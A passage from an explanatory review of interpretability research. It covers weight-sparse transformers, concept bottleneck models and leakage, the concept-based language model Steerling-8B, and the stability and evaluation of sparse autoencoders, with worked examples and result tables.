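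A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The error occurs because the unit for depth is graded. The transparency argument needs this kind of evidence, in which researchers use named units and the links between them to predict a new error.

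These circuits cover simple tasks that the researchers chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. For each one, a language model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then removed the weight and tested where restoring it recovered its effect. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

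They tested the OpenAI model, a sparse and an ordinary model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
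| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design. Training for sparsity raised the share of reliably interpretable weights about sixfold, but most of the weights left after sparse training still failed the test. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most just match particular words. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

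Sparse connections may not be the only reason the OpenAI models are more readable, because these models also allowed only one activation in four to be nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between readability and performance. Their models need far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

They tested discreteness by forcing every unit in a finished circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but not all. Making a model's connections sparser made its circuits smaller but generally harder to reduce to on-off units. Some of the units that didn't work with only two values were still easy to describe. One had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others increased steadily through the text so that the model attended more to recent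 words.

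## What happens when the names are built in during training?

A designer can also choose the names first and train each unit to match one. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a list of activities between 0 and 1, one for each named concept, and a predictor f calculates the answer from that list alone:

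y = f(g(x))

The training data must therefore contain the right concepts for each example as well as the right answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a picture of a bird. The encoder misses the bird's striped chest, so the predictor chooses the wrong species. A person who sees the stripes can switch "striped chest" on and rerun the predictor, which then chooses the right species.

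In the original version, the predictor is a weighted sum, so we can read how much each concept counts towards each answer. Every unit has a name and lies on the path to the output, but the design doesn't guarantee that a unit carries only the information its name describes.

### Leakage

Suppose a model has to distinguish two bird species, A and B, which both have striped chests and don't differ in any other named concept. If the encoder and predictor train together, mistakes about the species also change the encoder. Training could then give "striped chest" an activity of 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B. If an activity above 0.5 counts as "yes", the unit is correct for every bird. But the predictor can also identify the species every time by calculating 20 × (activity − 0.9), which is 1 for species A and −1 for species B.

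Suppose someone inspects a bird of species B, agrees that its chest is striped, and sets the unit to 1. The result rises from −1 to 2, and the model's answer changes from B, which was correct, to A. The person described the chest accurately, but the predictor was using the unit for something else.

This is leakage, which Madsen and colleagues trace to a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. Measuring the unit's accuracy on chests would not reveal the leakage, because the unit is right every time.

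Bad labels can cause a similar problem even if the two parts train separately. CUB, a set of bird pictures often used for concept bottlenecks, gives every picture of a species the same concept labels. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind may therefore be labeled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible. A unit can fit that label only by recognizing the species from other features. For their own experiment, they chose pictures in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

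### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to train the encoder on the concept labels and, separately, the predictor on the correct concepts, so that errors in predicting the species don't change the encoder. Rounding each activity to 0 or 1 also helps, since 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with separate training and rounded concepts are much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the example, because a predictor that uses only the named concepts has to guess between species A and B if they have the same ones.

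Rounded units, like the on-off codes of a codebook, can't carry hidden information in intermediate activity. But rounding isn't enough if the two parts still train together, because the encoder could switch on "crested head" for every bird of species A, whether or not it has a crest. We could detect those errors by checking the unit against which birds actually have crests.

Another approach gives the extra information a place of its own. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues describe hybrid bottlenecks, in which the predictor receives the named concepts c and a list of unnamed numbers z:

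y = f(c, z)

Species A and B could then differ in z. But z could also carry a second copy of "striped chest", and switching off the named unit would leave that copy in place. CB-LLM, a 2025 language model with a hybrid bottleneck, uses adversarial training to prevent this. One network is trained to recover the concepts from z, while the model is trained to make that network fail. This removes duplicates from the unnamed part, but it doesn't directly stop a named unit from carrying extra information.

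Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Gao and colleagues say this captures nuances, such as the different senses of a word. A vector also has more room than a number for information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. For most of their datasets, a model writes five captions for each image, and a program deletes the names of the classes and of broader groups. A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the captions. It never receives the image, and its errors never change the captioning model. To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how far the score for the correct class falls.

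They describe this design as free of leakage by construction and report accuracy competitive with image-based bottlenecks. The design does stop information from bypassing the text, but a phrase can still convey information beyond its literal meaning. If the captioning model wrote "perched upright" more often for one species, regardless of the bird's posture, the classifier could use that pattern to identify the species. A reader would then wrongly conclude that posture mattered.

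### Do concept bottlenecks help people decide?

Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people in two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the model used six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they sorted pictures into two species of sparrow using concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest". The researchers trained the encoder and predictor separately.

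Each person classified ten items, with one of four levels of help. The model was right about eight of the ten. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. For sparrows, both groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group that saw only the answer did not. But the groups with concepts weren't significantly better than the answer-only group, and they were only two or three points more accurate than the model alone.

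Seeing concepts should help people most when the model is wrong, since they might notice the mistaken concept. In the email study, people who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of the items that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. In the sparrow study, the groups did not differ significantly on such items.

People were generally more likely to change a concept if the model had detected it wrongly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. They were right 88% of the time when they had changed something and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to see, and a white throat is easier to see than an "operational tone".

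About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy for sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. This comparison favours the concept group, because there was no equivalent way to exclude less engaged people from the other group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference, since excluding the same kind of people in the email study didn't raise accuracy.

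People who had changed concepts also trusted the system slightly less. In both studies, they were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that it could outperform a novice, which may be a reasonable response to seeing its mistakes.

### A library for a language model

A language model has to deal with almost any subject, so it needs more than the six concepts that were enough for two sparrows. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B to meet the five conditions they had proposed for a faithful explanation. It has eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Steerling fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write from left to right.

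The concepts come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model gave each of 44 million short passages about 10 to 15 free-form tags. Atlas grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together, and discarded about 17,000 clusters that weren't coherent. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and Atlas merged any with nearly the same meaning. The final list also includes about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics related to AI alignment.

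A smaller model used this list to label the 11 billion passages of the training text, but its labels are rough. A language model scored the smaller model's labels for new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. The average score was 2.94. In earlier checks, people had rated labels about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. Even allowing for this difference, Steerling learned many of its concepts partly from passages that barely mention them.

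### Do people recognize the concepts?

A language model can write a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages and ranked them by lift, which is a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency in all passages. A word that makes up 2% of the words in a concept's passages and 0.1% of all words has a lift of 20.

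Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and rated how clearly each list formed a single concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. People judged the list to be a recognizable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without being told where each name came from:

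| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Atlas names a list of words at least as well as people do. The advantage was also larger for the more coherent lists, as we would expect if the names described something real in the words. But a name can be the best description of a poor list, and nearly half of the responses in the first part reported no clear concept.

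The study also tests the library, whose names Atlas produced before the model existed. It does not test whether Steerling's units match their names after training.

### Named, unnamed and left over

For each token, Steerling's main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would use h directly to score every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

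h = k + u + ε

k = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>K<sub>i</sub>

u = Σ<sub>j</sub> b<sub>j</sub>U<sub>j</sub>

The named part k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors K<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by its activity a<sub>i</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1. The unnamed part u is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times the number of named ones. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels. The residual ε is the rest of h.

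The score of an output token y is the sum of the contributions from the three parts, where W<sub>y</sub> is the list of weights for that token:

ℓ<sub>y</sub> = k·W<sub>y</sub> + u·W<sub>y</sub> + ε·W<sub>y</sub>

We can divide the first two terms into one contribution per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. Explanations usually cover a whole passage, so they sum contributions over many tokens and can involve more concepts.

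The three parts add up to h exactly even if the names are wrong, because the residual offsets any error in a concept's activity. When we test a concept by lowering its activity, we have to keep the residual fixed. If we recalculated it from the same h, it would cancel the change and the output would stay the same.

### How Steerling learns to use the concepts

Training minimizes the sum of four losses, with equal weights in the main training run:

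- **Language loss** measures how badly the model predicts the missing tokens.
- **Concept loss** compares the activities of the named concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model first calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π<sub>t</sub>(1 − a<sub>t</sub>), where a<sub>t</sub> is the concept's activity at token t. With activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
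- **Reconstruction loss** is the squared distance between the unnamed part and what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. It trains the unnamed part to supply what the named part lacks, which leaves less for the residual.
- **Independence loss** penalizes correlations between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The independence loss detects only linear relationships. If a number in the named part is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in the unnamed part is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first number determines the second.

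To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the named part with one calculated from the correct labels. This reduced how much extra information the language loss could push into the named concepts. They did this every time at the start and half the time later in the main run. They phased it out during the last 150 billion of 1.35 trillion tokens, because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

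They tested this remedy in a smaller model by measuring alignment, which is how well the words that a concept makes more likely match its name. When they kept using the correct labels half the time, alignment rose to about 3.7 out of 5. When they reduced the share to zero early in training, alignment stayed near 2.6. The two versions did equally well on language tasks. So the remedy makes concepts match their names much better, but alignment isn't a direct measure of leakage, since a concept could promote all the right words and still carry information about something else.

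### What the contribution score measures

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability for the 8B model:

| Measure | After main training | After the last 150 billion tokens | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
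| Alignment with names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from concepts rather than the residual:

contribution = (|k·W<sub>y</sub>| + |u·W<sub>y</sub>|) / (|k·W<sub>y</sub>| + |u·W<sub>y</sub>| + |ε·W<sub>y</sub>|)

Suppose an output score of 5.0 consists of 3.0 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. The contribution is (3.0 + 1.5) / 5.0 = 0.9, but the named share is 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.6. If the named concepts supplied 0.5 and the unnamed ones 4.0, the contribution would still be 0.9, but the named share would be 0.1.

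The coverage condition concerns named units, so assessing it requires the named share, which none of the four measures gives. A contribution of 0.876 could come from a model that relies mainly on named concepts or from one that hardly uses them. In a test on a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues replaced the unnamed concepts' vectors with a more compact version, and the contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. They hadn't changed the design of the named part, so the score depends on the unnamed part as well.

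Taking absolute values can also make a large residual look small. If the named concepts contribute 3.0, the unnamed ones −2.5 and the residual 0.5, the output score is 1.0, and half of it comes from the residual. But in absolute values, the named and unnamed concepts together contribute 5.5 / 6.0, or about 0.92.

The model could have reached its low concept loss of 0.002 with hardly any ability to tell which concepts are present, because almost all concepts are absent from any given passage. The smaller labelling model predicted about eight of the 33,732 concepts per passage in its test. If eight are present, a model that gives every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, has a loss of about 0.0022. Precision and recall would be more informative, as they would be for the rare concepts in the tests of single units.

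### Do the units match their names?

To measure alignment in the 8B model, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most. A language model then rates how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. A rating of 3 means some tokens are relevant but many aren't, and 4 means most are. The average of 3.77 is encouraging, particularly since it was already 3.73 before any training aimed at the words each concept promotes. But the same language model also wrote the tags and names, so an independent judge would make a stronger test.

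Alignment also measures only a concept's effect on the output, not when the concept becomes active. Steerling uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to add its vector to the hidden state. A "dog" concept that raises the scores of "leash" and "puppy" would have excellent alignment even if it became active for foxes.

The difference showed when Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, no matter how strongly they added the vector. The model had never encountered such a change in training, so steering it this way also fails the validity condition. They then trained the model in four short phases to activate a concept when they added its vector, and to make the words associated with that concept more likely.

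Language-model judges scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for quality. These are the averages for 72 concepts:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding its vector, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding its vector, after the last 150 billion tokens | 1.25 | 1.06 |

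Adding a concept's vector made the concept more prominent than asking for it in words did, but the writing was considerably worse. To remove a concept, the vector was subtracted instead. Subtracting the one for academic and commercial publishing made words about publishing less likely, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The vector had been suppressing those words, and its name described only the words it promoted. Madsen and colleagues prevented these increases by subtracting only the vector's positive contributions to each word's score.

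*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that language models should have explicit concepts by design, but Shani recognizes that this doesn't settle what it means for a model to represent a concept. We still need to distinguish a concept that the model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the label. Shani suggests adapting tests of whether features persist when researchers retrain a model from a different starting point. Built-in names would make such tests easier, because "dog" has the same position in every copy and researchers wouldn't have to search for the matching unit. They could give two copies the same texts and compare when their "dog" concepts become active.

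Shani also warns that fixing the concepts too early could make a model miss distinctions it would otherwise have learned. Steerling's unnamed concepts allow for such distinctions, but they also leave a large part of the model that nobody can read by name.

### What the names cost

Steerling averages 51.6% across seven benchmarks. The six similar-sized models that Madsen and colleagues compare it with average 57.8%, and their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling does better than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap is wider after instruction training, when Steerling averages 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models average 45.4%.

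These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. For models that write from left to right, ten times as much computing power lowered the error by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For models that fill in blanks, the figures were 11% and 15%.

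This doesn't mean that concepts make models learn faster, because part of the improvement comes from the concept module's shrinking share of the parameters. The library has the same number of concepts at every size, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. But Steerling took about 760 times as much computing power to train as the largest models they trained without concepts. Measuring the penalty at full size would require training the same 8B model without the concept module.

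In the smaller models, both contribution and alignment improved with more computing power. Extrapolating from those models predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87 for Steerling, compared with the actual 0.876 and 3.77. So the trend continued at a much larger size, though a little more weakly than expected.

A strict bottleneck, which has no residual, would reduce performance more, and Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. When they removed it from a smaller model, contribution rose to 1 by definition, but accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

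### The network behind the concepts

The concept module comes after 32 ordinary transformer layers, which compute a distributed hidden state. The module uses this state to compute the activities of its named concepts. Those activities form a local code, but the sum that the module passes on is distributed.

The module has 134,928 concept vectors, named and unnamed, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another and some must overlap. Madsen and colleagues say the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector, but different combinations of concepts can still add up to the same hidden state, like the dark red and medium salmon that landed on the same point. We can tell which combination the model used only because a separate part of the network computed the concepts' activities.

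Steerling can also estimate which input words influenced an output. It gradually changes each word from a blank to the actual word and adds up the effects on the output score. Its training inputs normally include blanks, so a blank is a more reasonable starting point than an input that never appeared in training. But the resulting ranking of input words doesn't show the steps from those words to a concept.

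If a concept became active in the wrong place, like the "tumour" unit in the medical example, we would still have to analyse the distributed activity in those 32 layers to find out why.

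## How much can be read from ordinary distributed codes?

Most networks in use have no concept module like Steerling's. To judge whether named units make a network more transparent, we have to compare them with ordinary layers analysed with good tools. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To deal with superposition, a sparse autoencoder looks for a list of directions that is longer than the list of units. An encoder turns the layer's activity x into feature activities z<sub>i</sub>, most of which are zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d<sub>i</sub> by its activity and adds up the results:

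x̂ = b + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activity and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. A version called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activities. Neither version needs labels. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

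The lists of features can be very long. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied a layer of 2,304 numbers in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their autoencoders had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active per token. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, according to the same paper. A later study of a much larger model found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening it made the model keep returning to the subject of the bridge, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

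*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a reconstruction objective alone can't separate two features that always occur together. If every dog in the data were on a leash, a single direction for "dog on a leash" would meet that objective as well as separate directions for "dog" and "leash".

The model computes with x, not with z, so the claim that the features belong to the model, and are not just a convenient way to describe its activity, needs support. Three kinds of evidence count against that claim.

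### Different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and received the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

To compare two autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize their average similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

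This is a much better match than Gurnee and colleagues found between single units in separately trained copies of GPT-2. But they were comparing different networks, while here the network is the same, so the differences come entirely from the tool.

If each autoencoder finds a different part of one long list of real features, features found by only one should become rare as researchers train more autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trained nine, and about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they included more autoencoders, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

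Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well where it would be active. But features shared by more of the autoencoders tended to have better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

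The instability also depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Longer training increased the overlap, while longer feature lists reduced it. Overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the standard penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller standard autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct defence, showing that the unstable features lie in subspaces that do recur from one run to the next. In the rotated code for coloured shapes, for example, one autoencoder might describe a plane by colour and shape and another by two mixtures of them, so none of their directions match even though both have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features individually have little effect on the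 model, and they built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several runs. These results support the claim that the autoencoder has found something real in the model, but only at the level of planes and larger subspaces, and a name given to one unstable direction still applies only to the training run that produced it.

### Features that split and merge

The number of features is also the researcher's choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any number gives a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

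The first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller one lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller one already had that information, which is now included twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was a feature for "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's, which shows that the smaller one's set of features was incomplete.

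A longer list has the opposite problem, because the penalty on activity is lower for features that represent combinations. Suppose "blue" has the direction (1, 0), "square" has the direction (0, 1), and a blue square produces the activity (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct it with activities of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, so a single "blue square" feature would have the direction (0.71, 0.71). It gives the same reconstruction with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. An autoencoder with enough room will therefore learn nine features for the combinations of three colours and three shapes, even if the model itself represents the six parts separately.

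Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a first one with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

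The parts explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, so "Einstein" may be partly a sum of scientist, German and so on, and partly a feature in its own right. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

A related fault can make a feature's name misleading. Paulo and Belrose describe cases in which a specific feature, such as one for the token "lion", can keep a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", from being active on that token. Someone who trusted the general feature's name would wrongly conclude from its inactivity that the model had not represented the first letter.

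### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the true features when those features are known in advance. They generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features, particularly the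 rare ones.

In real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. In one, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so that chance decided which inputs favour which feature. These are the results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features:

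| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a property such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

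The partly random versions also had features that were easy to describe. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which of 100 passages would activate that feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. But half of the passages activated the feature, so a high score is weak evidence of precision for a feature that is rarely active.

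No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' table matches the trained autoencoders on all three tests, so their claim that the baselines match is true only if we take the best baseline for each test. Across all their layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. On the editing test, the baseline with fixed random directions scored close to the 0.5 that an edit that changed nothing would score, so it had barely learned to edit.

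The version that did match on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction can still learn a lot within this limit. The results therefore show that the usual tests are weak, but not that trained directions are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders.

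Others have found the same weakness in the tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to untrained transformers and found features about as interpretable as those from trained ones. A random transformer still passes on differences between the words it receives, so a feature with a clear description may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the most widely used collection of tests and found that two of its measures were too unreliable to use. The others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

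### Do people find directions easier to understand than single units?

None of these tests involved people. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used human participants to compare single units with directions. They took 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each unit, they found the 300 pictures that activated it most and split the layer's activity on those pictures into ten directions. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

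On each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then decided which of two new pictures belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their attention checks, 15,720 answers in all:

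| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Both sets of pictures matched for type of object | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| With added synthetic pictures | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment deals with a shortcut. If all the weakly activating pictures show monkeys, a participant can rule out the new picture of a monkey without understanding what the other pictures have in common. Colin and colleagues matched the two sets as well as they could, but they say this only partly worked.

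Directions had a significant advantage over single units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In the second experiment, if people guessed whenever they didn't recognize the pattern, they recognized it on about 52% of single-unit trials and about 70% of direction trials.

The participants judged one direction at a time, and a direction that stands for one visual pattern is a local unit on a different set of axes, so this result need not count against local codes. The experiments show that the individual units of an ordinary network often don't match its concepts, as we would expect from superposition. They don't show that people can read a pattern spread over many directions, and they include no network trained to have discrete or named units.

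Colin and colleagues also did not include a comparison with random directions, which had seemed as meaningful as units in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiments on BERT. They describe their score only as a measure of how unambiguous a feature looks, because people can see that pictures belong together without being able to explain why.

They also checked whether the network uses the features. Removing a direction lowered the score of the network's answer more than removing a single unit did, except in the earliest block of layers. But removing a direction can change the activity of many units at once, so a random change of the same size would have been a useful control.

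### Replacing a representation with an equation

Even a good list of features doesn't show which item has which role, as in the example of the red apple and the green pear. The directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks solve this problem by combining each item, or filler, with a role, such as subject or object.

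Their hypothesis is that a network's code for an input has the form

W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the vector for a filler and r<sub>i</sub> is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of products of each number in one vector with each number in the other. W then stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it.

Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The code for CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and the code for AC is (1, 3). Both are easy to read because each number is the value of one letter. If the matrix W rotates the codes 45 degrees clockwise, they become (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41). Neither number in a code stands for a single letter any more, but each code is still a sum of letter values times role vectors, which are now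 rotated, and a later layer can undo the rotation.

The method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. A researcher proposes a set of roles, such as each letter's position in a list.
2. A training procedure finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the equation as close as possible to the network's own activity.
3. The researcher puts the equation's output in place of that activity and counts how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

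McCoy and colleagues first used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When roles combined a letter's position from the left and from the right, the equation could replace the network's activity almost perfectly. Average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and design, and 97.3% in the other. When every letter had the same role, the replacement failed. Defining each role by the neighbouring letters worked less well than using positions, although it gave the equation 729 roles instead of 21. So the equation doesn't succeed merely because it has many adjustable numbers.

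They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. They replaced the model's activity for the variable parts of each input at every layer. The roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object", and each token's code included the tokens before it. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

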